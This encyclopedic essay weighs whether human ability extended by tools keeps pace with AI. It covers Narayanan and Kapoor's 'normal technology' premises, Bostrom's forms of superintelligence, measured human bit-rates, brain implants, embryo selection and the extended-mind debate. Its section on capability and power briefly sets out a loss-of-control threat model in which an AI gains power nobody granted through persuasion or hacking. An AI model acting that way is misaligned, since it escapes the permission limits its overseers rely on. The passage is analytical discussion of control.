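# Human thinking extended by technology, compared with machine speed and control

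## The question and its terms

People use writing, numerals, instruments, computers and organisations to extend what their brains can do, and each generation inherits more of these than the last. Whether these aids count as part of human ability matters a good deal in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks that otherwise require human thought. If human ability means what a brain can do alone, it has changed very little in recorded history, and a machine that keeps improving will sooner or later pass it. If it includes tools, it grows with technology, including AI. The choice of definition affects how likely it seems that people can control AI systems that work much faster than they do.

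In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons of humans with AI should count the tools people use. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, so the word does not imply a small effect. They present the essay as a worldview, offer its forecasts as the median outcome, and leave out military AI. The world they describe has AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. A stronger model would therefore not by itself refute their view, as they point out in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

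### Two pictures

The essay criticizes a drawing common in writing about AI risk, which places species along a line of intelligence, with people partway along and AI far to the right. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) gives the reasoning behind such drawings in *Plenty of Room Above Us*. He argues that human intelligence is where it is because of accidents of evolution, such as slow-firing neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal, so the human level is only "a minor pit stop" on the way to whatever physics allows.

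The distances on the line matter as well as the order. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a version in which the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether measured by neurons or by how much evolution it took to produce the difference. If that version is right, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might cross the whole human range in far less time, so people should expect little warning.

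Narayanan and Kapoor replace it with another drawing, which shows humanity's power rising with technology while the brain stays the same. People today can alter the planet's climate with much the same bodies as their distant ancestors, and compared with those ancestors they are already, in a sense, superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the standard statement of the rival view, allows that the collective intelligence of present-day humanity might approach superintelligence against a Pleistocene baseline. Both sides therefore accept that human power has risen with technology, but they disagree about whether AI is one of the tools that raise it or something separate that overtakes it.

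Part of the disagreement is about whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can when the comparison is between species. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against a single scale in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Turning that into one number requires listing the tasks, weighting them and combining the scores, and there will always be another set of weights that is about as reasonable but gives a very different answer. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and liable to errors that few people would make.

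This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case less than it may seem to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that a silly mistake does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The worry about AI doesn't strictly require a scale either, because a system that beat people at every task would score higher however the tasks were weighted.

### The argument in five premises

The essay does not number its steps, but its case about human ability and control comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

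- P1. Biology does not fix human ability, because technology raises it.
- P2. AI is one such technology, so there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.
- P3. People are slow, but speed matters in few real tasks, since most call for neither long high-speed calculation nor very fast reactions.
- P4. Where speed does matter, people build narrow automatic tools to do the fast part and keep control of the whole.
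- P5. In many other tasks chance limits how well anyone can do, and people already perform close to that limit.
- Conclusion. AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, and controlling them is therefore a tractable problem.

P2 is largely a proposal about what to compare with what. P3, P4 and P5 are claims about the world that evidence can support or weaken. Under P3, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that machines dramatically outperform people at chess. Their example for P4 is the control of nuclear reactors.

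P5 rests on irreducible error, the statistical term for the error that even the best possible performer would make because the outcome depends partly on chance. Someone who calls the toss of a fair coin will be wrong half the time, however much computing power they use. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting geopolitical events is closer to this than to chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. In their later guide they add that the limit can change. Better polling makes better election forecasts possible, and research done with AI may improve how people forecast, so an advance in AI can improve both human and machine performance.

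Narayanan and Kapoor conclude only that control becomes "much more tractable" if their premises hold, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Control here means keeping a process within chosen bounds, by setting limits in advance or by correcting it as it runs. It does not require a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor regard requiring that approval as an extreme case, in which the person tends to approve actions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins.

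### Three forms of superintelligence

The rival view also needs careful definition, because "smarter than people" can mean several things. Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions of them.

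A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain, running at ten thousand times the biological rate. Such an emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate equal 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break.

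A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Companies and academic fields are less capable collectives that already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a machine version, in which very large numbers of near-identical AI instances continuously share knowledge. Human colleagues have to explain things to each other, whereas these instances could directly exchange the adjustments that training makes to a model, so that all of them would have what one had learned.

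A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom relies on analogy to explain this, since nobody can give an example of a thought that people are unable to have. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, describes his comparison between people and other animals: a chimpanzee cannot follow an algebra proof that a person can, however much time it has.

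The forms suit different tasks. In the same summary's example, someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. A collective does best at work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom still expects that each form could eventually produce the others, and so could indirectly do anything they can.

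The premises do not answer all three forms equally well. P3 and P4 are the claims that speed seldom decides anything and that people can manage the cases where it does, so they answer the speed form but not the quality form. Against a mind that could grasp what people cannot, the argument has to rely on P2, the premise that people equipped with AI share in whatever AI can do, and on P5, the premise that the best performance on many tasks already leaves little room for improvement. The collective form is the hardest to place, because human institutions are also collectives and P1 already counts them on the human side.

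### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor want to replace the word "intelligence" in the discussion with two terms, capability and power. Capability is what a system can do on a given kind of task. Power is the ability to modify one's environment, and it depends on resources and permissions as well as capability. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is highly capable at one task but has almost no power. A bank clerk of ordinary ability who is allowed to release payments has a fair amount of power over other people's money.

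The distinction is older than their essay. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

Current AI systems show the difference between capability and power. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. On its own, the model only takes in tokens and produces more tokens, which have no effect until somebody acts on them. An AI agent connects the model to software tools, so that some of its output works as commands to open a file, run a program or send a message. The results return to the model as tokens, it produces the next command, and the cycle repeats over many steps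 without a person instructing it at each one. The same model, with the same capability at writing text, has much more power in an agent that may move money than in one that may only read a calendar.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to loss of control into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems growing power, and then that power leads to loss of control. They say that people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and so concentrate on alignment, the effort to stop even a very powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capability from turning into power. One way they propose to do this is the rule of "least privilege" from computer security, which gives a system access only to what its task needs. They say in the guide that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system,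 and should, so that it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

The obvious reply is that permissions can change. People grant them, and systems sometimes gain them through software errors. A system that was good enough at persuasion or hacking could gain power nobody meant it to have, which is presumably why Narayanan and Kapoor give persuasion so much weight in their conclusion.

### Four comparisons

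The question "Is AI better than people?" can't be answered without specifying what tools the people have. Comparisons can involve at least four arrangements: a person using only brain and body, a person with ordinary tools (such as paper, reference books or a calculator), a person with AI, and AI alone. Writers switch between these without noticing, or notice the switch only when their opponents make it.

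In the exchange over P5, for example, Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, objected that evolution on the African savanna put no pressure on anyone to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think that people have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied by asking whether he thought they meant that a savanna-dweller brought forward in time could predict elections. They had meant trained teams with data and simple software. Alexander had also stressed that human performance is not fixed, which he saw as a point against them but they regarded as their own premise.

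Long multiplication shows how much depends on the choice. To multiply 4,738 by 6,295 unaided, a person has to form sixteen products of single digits, carry correctly, and remember four intermediate results (23,690, 426,420, 947,600 and 28,428,000) while adding them to get 29,825,710. Most people cannot do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list a very limited working memory and slow, attention-consuming arithmetic among the well-known human weaknesses relative to machines, and both make this problem hard. With the same brain, the same person can probably solve it in a few minutes using pencil and paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results, and can solve it in seconds using a calculator.

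Calculators outperform people in arithmetic, as Bostrom remarks, and the margin is enormous when the person is unaided. Someone with pencil and paper is slower than the calculator but, if careful, just as accurate. Someone with a calculator is slower only by the few seconds it takes to key in the numbers. An AI agent does not change this much. It can write out the intermediate lines as tokens, much as a person does on paper, or it can pass both numbers to a calculator program and copy back the result. Using the calculator program, the agent alone does far better than an unaided person and as well as a person who has the agent or just a calculator.

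The cases differ again on a longer task, such as a million multiplications that each start from the previous result. At ten seconds each, a person with a calculator would need almost four months, working day and night. Someone who can write a short program, or ask an AI system to write one, matches the machine again but no longer follows the steps. P2 compares AI with people acting with AI, and a draw is the easiest result in that comparison because a person who has the machine can always adopt its answer. The score is the same whether the person planned and checked the whole calculation or only made the request, though only someone who planned and checked it is well placed to notice when the machine has gone wrong.

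## What biology fixes, and how far the brain can be altered

According to P1, technology raises human ability while the brain stays the same. However good the tools are, the brain still does part of the work, and a person can direct or check an AI system only as fast as they can read, decide and type. Psychologists and physiologists have measured most of these speeds. Their results show roughly what an unaided person can do and how much anyone might gain by altering the brain directly.

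### Reaction time and working memory

The fastest nerve fibres in the human body carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and the slowest at about one. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, fires only a few electrical pulses a second on average. The cells that connect the eye to the brain reach about 50 pulses a second when the stimulus is strong.

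Evolution has done little to speed this up. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their electrical rhythms barely changed, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that this is because muscle works at much the same pace in all mammals, so commands must reach it in about the same time whatever the size of the brain.

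In the simplest test of human speed, people press a button when a light comes on. Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, tested about 1,500 people and found an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delay in their equipment. Someone whose arm is already moving can use what they see to correct the movement in about 100 milliseconds. Smeets, Oostwoud Wijdenes and Brenner (2016) note that this matches the time signals need to travel from the retina to the arm muscles. Starting a movement takes longer because the person first has to be fairly sure that something has happened.

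Reactions slow down further when there is a choice to make. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people respond to one of two to ten lamps, each with its own key, and found that the delay grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. The usual modern form of Hick's law is

T = T₀ + a log₂ N

where T is the reaction time, N is the number of equally likely alternatives, and T₀ covers the time needed to see the lamp and move the finger. The logarithm counts bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a choice among eight lamps carries three bits. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in these units and found a steady rate of about 5 bits per second, which makes *a* about a fifth of a second. Going from two lamps to eight would then add about 0.4 seconds.

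Practice can greatly reduce the extra time people need when they have more choices. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people took no longer with many choices than with few. The extra time can also be small from the start when the response comes naturally. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people who had to choose which of two targets to look at needed only about 40 milliseconds more than they did with one. Hick's slope therefore depends heavily on how familiar the task is. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* also quotes a theoretical objection from the psychologist Donald Laming: Claude Shannon's theorem on the capacity of a communication channel assumes that the sender can encode messages efficiently in batches, and someone who faces one lamp at a time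 cannot do that.

Nelson Cowan's review *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) puts the capacity of working memory, which holds material while a person thinks about it, at about four chunks. A chunk is any unit the person already knows, such as a word or a familiar date. Training helps people work around this limit without changing it. Zheng and Meister describe memory athletes who imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items they are memorising along the route. One record holder took 12.74 seconds to memorise the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards, and recalled it several minutes later.

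Language is slow as well. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for spoken instruction. Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) puts the average for silent reading of English non-fiction at 238.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, who work at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements like these from most of a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their method counts only those differences between actions that matter to the task. In symbols,

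I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A), the entropy of a person's actions, measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything that has led up to the action. Zheng and Meister treat this remaining uncertainty as noise. For example, hitting a key a millisecond late doesn't change the letter typed. If the work contains no errors, they set H(A|C) to zero.

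Their main example is a very good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for a total of nearly 48 bits per second. But English is far more predictable than that, and most people who have read as far as "the next let" can guess what follows. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second, equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities every second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

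Most people type more slowly. A Finnish team that recorded 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), which by the same arithmetic is a little over 4 bits per second.

Hand movement might be what limits human speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so inspecting it means taking in about 65 bits. In a recent record, the competitor inspected the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then solved it in a little over 7 seconds. If hand movement were the main limit, inspecting the cube should have taken much less time than turning it.

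Ten bits per second is a round number for a fairly wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second, for memorizing binary digits and for choice reactions, to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. They give 39 for speech, taken from a study of 17 languages, but acknowledge that this figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. At one bit per character, ordinary narration comes to only 13. Their estimate of 28 to 45 for reading is probably high, since Brysbaert's average reading speed works out at about 20. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower estimate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental processes that select what a person attends to. The researchers varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and calculated the limit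 from the point where accuracy dropped.

The main published criticism is that all this leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates the rate by counting 14 major groups of joints, allowing each ten positions, and sampling them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Paradromics makes brain implants and has an interest in a high figure. The calculation also repeats the mistake of counting the keys on a keyboard, because it treats each joint as independent of the others and each position as unrelated to the one before. Joints move together, and a knee is usually close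 to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the real figure must be a good deal lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits per second.

The criticism does not apply to the estimate for deliberate tasks. Sauerbrei called the argument about those "pretty airtight", and Paradromics allows that conscious decisions may top out at around 10 bits per second. Jiang notes, however, that all the measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head that is never expressed in action.

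The estimate also doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and picks one of thirty legal moves has produced about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. The estimated rate does limit how much a person can take in and act on. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information as fast as a champion card memorizer, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

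Nobody knows what limits the information rate of human behaviour. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains, yet even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suspect that the limit comes from doing one thing at a time. They think thought may have inherited this from the steering of early animals, which could move in only one direction at once. But they say this doesn't explain how the brain imposes the limit, which anyone hoping to engineer a faster brain would first need to know.

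### The Flynn effect

Unaided mental ability can change even though nerves are slow. During the twentieth century, scores on intelligence tests, which people took without tools or help, rose in many countries. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. His *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and publishers periodically reset the average because scores keep moving away from it.

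*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Full-scale IQ scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade. Scores on tests of abstract reasoning with unfamiliar material rose by about 4.1 points a decade, and scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose by about half that. A population's genes cannot change quickly enough to explain these gains. Suggested causes include longer schooling, better nutrition, less childhood disease, smaller families and work that calls for more abstract thought, but researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

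In several rich countries, the rise in intelligence test scores has stopped or reversed. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the records of Norwegian men tested for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, which is difficult to explain by immigration or by less able parents having more children. *Looking for Flynn Effects in a Recent Online U.S. Adult Sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) compared nearly 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning, matrix reasoning and number series, but rose in the mental rotation of objects. People chose to take the test, so these trends may partly reflect changes in who took it.

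It is harder to settle what the IQ gains measure. At 2.8 points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score about 72 today, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and nobody believes that half the population was intellectually disabled. Flynn argued that modern people have learned to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which the tests reward. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) examined five data sets and found that the relation between subtest scores and the underlying abilities had shifted between generations, so the gains cannot simply be gains in general intelligence.

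This evidence gives P1 real but limited support. Surroundings can change how well people perform mental tasks unaided by about a standard deviation over two generations, even if part of that change reflects different habits of thought. The reversals show that the gains do not continue by themselves. None of this evidence suggests that people now take in or put out information any faster.

### Brain implants

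The most direct way to address the speed limit is to change how the brain connects with the outside world. A brain–computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands or words. In the versions that work best, surgeons place tiny electrodes in the areas that control movement, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which attempted sounds or finger movements. A language model then corrects likely errors.

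*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (June 2026) provides the best evidence from daily life. It follows a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over nearly two years he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, kept a full-time job, and produced 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. In formal tests, where he tried to say words shown on a screen, accuracy was over 99 per cent. At 56 words a minute, his two million words account for only about 580 of the 3,800 hours, so he was not producing words through the system for most of the time it was on.

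Other systems reach similar speeds. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) lists speech implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, which it says is still slower than natural speech. Another approach maps attempted finger movements to the keys of an ordinary keyboard. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, one user reached 110 characters a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and the other reached 47. The faster rate is about 22 words a minute, less than half the average in the Finnish study. The article describes this performance as rivalling able-bodied typing, which may be true of its accuracy but not of its speed.

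Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has made larger claims with less published evidence. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports a speed of 75 words a minute, which has not been scientifically certified. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), one participant has tested prototypes of new functions for making phone calls and instructing an AI agent, but the company has released no detailed data on their speed or accuracy. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had spoken words of her own choosing through its implant in real time.

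The figures in bits below assume five characters a word and one bit per character, as in the typing example.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction | 160 | 13 |
| Very fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant, fastest average above | 78 | 6.5 |
| Neuralink's claim for speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Speech implant, two years at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
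| Implant for finger typing, faster user | 22 | 1.8 |

Some people with brain implants can control a cursor as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, according to company figures reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The company puts the able-bodied range at 8 to 10 bits per second and says several participants have reached it and one has exceeded it. The comparison depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse on its own tasks, and less than 0.5 for a device worn on the head.

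These are large gains for people who had lost the use of their hands or voice. Musk expects much more, writing on 30 October 2026 that the output of Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". His reason, given in 2018 and quoted by Zheng and Meister, is that people have a "bandwidth problem" and cannot keep up with AI while they communicate through their fingers.

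Zheng and Meister think he is wrong about where the bottleneck is. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, and that he could just use a telephone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a similar case about input. The eyes already deliver far more data than a person can use, so an extra channel would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain tissue that interprets the data also improved. A healthy person could also get most of an implant's benefit from a device outside the skull, without surgery.

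Jiang's account is less dismissive. He distinguishes between how many signals an implant records, how much software can decode from them, and how much of the result the person would confirm as what they meant to say. More electrodes help with the first two. But an implant that read further into the brain would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, and somebody would have to choose between them. Predictive software can shorten the work by completing a sentence from a few chosen words, and Jiang expects real gains from this. But the words then come partly from the software, as when a phone suggests the rest of a message.

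The published evidence favours Musk's critics without proving them right. Typing is slow for most people, and an implant as fast as speech would about triple the average typist's output, but dictation already does that. An implant could go well beyond speech only if people had the faster inner stream that Jiang leaves open, and the speedcubing results show no sign of one. The participants in these trials have severe impairments, so the results do not directly show whether an able-bodied person could compose new sentences faster than they can say them. A trial showing this would be strong evidence for Musk's view.

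### Embryo selection and stimulant drugs

Altering the brain before it develops could in principle change the quality of thought as well as its speed. In embryo selection, a couple has several embryos created by in vitro fertilization and implants the one with the best polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain is

gain = i(n) × s

where s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos and i(n) is how far, in standard deviations, the best of n random draws lies above the average. For ten embryos i(n) is about 1.54.

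Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the IQ gains from selecting embryos in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Assuming that predicted IQ among the embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, they calculated an average gain of 4.2 points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of a hundred and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Returns fall quickly as the number of embryos rises, but gains from selection over several generations would add up. They also discussed making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would allow several rounds of selection in a laboratory before any child was born. Five rounds of choosing one in ten might yield up to 65 points.

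Existing scores are far too weak to give an s of 7.5. The genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population, so a score that explains a fraction R² of the variation in IQ gives s = 15 × √(R²/2), and an s of 7.5 requires a score that explains half the variation. Lee and colleagues (2018), in a genetic study of 1.1 million people, built scores that explained 7 to 10 per cent of the variation in cognitive performance. At 10 per cent, the best of ten embryos would gain about 5 points. This overestimates the gain, because such scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

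*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ would gain about 2.5 points over the average embryo. The paper also tested the method on height, which is easier to predict, in large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was usually not the tallest. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American firm, was offering couples gains of more than six IQ points. Nobody can check such a promise for years, because an embryo implanted in 2026 will not become an adult until the mid-2040s.

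Drugs work within hours, but their effects are small. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, and by about 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12, and dexamphetamine had no significant effect. On an IQ-like scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, though the trials mostly used short laboratory tests of particular skills.

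On harder problems, the drugs may not help. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but their solutions were slightly worse. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate.

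| Method | Likely gain for a healthy person | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | None yet shown over speech or an ordinary mouse | Days to months after surgery |
| Embryo selection, best of ten | About 2.5 to 5 IQ points with existing scores, 11.5 with a near-ideal one | About 20 years |
| Stimulant drugs | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on laboratory tests | Hours, and it wears off |

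While it lasted, the Flynn effect raised scores more than any of these would, by about 8 IQ points over thirty years, and it reached whole populations without direct intervention in the brain. Repeated selection in the laboratory could eventually produce much larger gains, but the people born from it would need two decades to grow up. For P1 to hold over the next ten or twenty years, nearly all of the gain must come from tools and institutions outside the brain.

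## What it means for a tool to extend a mind

Some people who say that technology extends the mind mean literally that a tool such as a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Others mean that the mind stays in the head and works better with the notebook's support. A tool can also do a task in the person's place, as when someone copies a machine's answer without knowing how the machine reached it. Output rises in all three cases, so they can seem to support P1 equally well. The argument about control, however, depends on people still being able to tell when a tool has gone wrong.

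### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) proposed that a tool can literally be part of a person's thinking. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's. Philosophers call the general rule the parity principle, which says that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

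Their best-known example applies the rule to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address in it and walks there too.

- Information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what someone does. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
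- The address in the notebook plays the same part for Otto as the address in memory plays for Inga.
- Being inside or outside the skull is not in itself a relevant difference.
- Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook holds part of his mind.

Most of the objections Clark and Chalmers discuss are attempts to find a relevant difference between Otto and Inga. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memories if she got drunk or had a brain injury. Looking things up in the notebook is slow, but a person with an unusually slow memory still has beliefs. Otto has to read the address, but the robot in *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and nobody thinks this stops them from being memories.

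Clark and Chalmers limit which outside sources count as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at it easily, automatically trusts what he finds there, and wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. They say the internet would fail several of these conditions for most users. According to a footnote, the paper lists its authors in order of how strongly they believe its thesis, and Clark has been its main defender since.

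### Coupling and scaffolding

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing what a process closely depends on with what is part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and cools, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room. Likewise, Otto's thinking may depend on his notebook but take place entirely in his brain. Adams and Aizawa also suggest that a process must involve thoughts that have meaning in their own right to count as mental. The ink in a notebook has meaning only because people have agreed on what the letters stand for.

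Clark replies that he never argued from close connection alone. In his view, the notebook qualifies because of the job it does, and the connection matters only because the notebook could not do that job without it. He also doubts that everything in the head passes the test of meaning, since a person can imagine a diagram whose symbols have only conventional meanings. The philosopher Robert Rupert objects that the notebook doesn't really do the same job as human memory, which has well-studied peculiarities that a notebook lacks. For example, people remember words better if they produced the words themselves, and old associations interfere with learning new ones. How much this matters depends on how closely two things must resemble each other to count as the same kind of thing, and no experiment is likely to settle that. *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects responses to the original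 paper, and the dispute has continued since.

In *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010), Kim Sterelny describes the same facts less dramatically by comparing thinking with digestion. People have small teeth and short guts because their ancestors cooked, so human digestion depends on pots and knives, but a saucepan is not part of anyone's stomach. Sterelny regards tools for thinking as scaffolding of the same kind, which people build, rely on and grow up adapted to. Some of these tools are private and trusted, like Otto's notebook, while others are public, like a library. On this view, the notebook is an extreme case of ordinary scaffolding, and there is no need to decide exactly where the mind stops.

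P1 depends only on this weaker claim. Clark, Adams and Sterelny can all agree that Otto reaches the museum with his notebook and might not without it. If ability means what someone can do with the tools they have, the notebook raises Otto's ability whether or not it is part of his mind. The literal claim that it is part of his mind could still matter morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious a wrong as interfering with the person, which would make stealing Otto's notebook more like injuring him than robbing him.

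### How a tool changes the task

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the term "cognitive artefact" for an object that holds, displays or processes information for people. In *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991), he wrote that someone watching the person and the object together sees improved performance, while the person using the object has a different task from before. For example, a shopping list replaces remembering twelve items with writing a list, remembering to take it and reading it in the shop, but it doesn't improve the shopper's memory.

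Norman also discusses number systems, which show how much an artefact's form matters. Multiplying 28 by 14 in Arabic numerals takes four products of single digits and one addition, 112 plus 280, to reach 392. In Roman numerals the same problem is XXVIII times XIV. Writing XIV as XIIII to avoid subtraction leaves six symbols to multiply by five, or thirty small products. Together they come to two Cs, one L, eleven Xs, four Vs and twelve Is, which the person still has to exchange for larger symbols to reach CCCXCII. Each product is easier than in Arabic numerals, but there are far more of them to keep track of. The Romans mostly calculated on counting boards and used the numerals to record the result.

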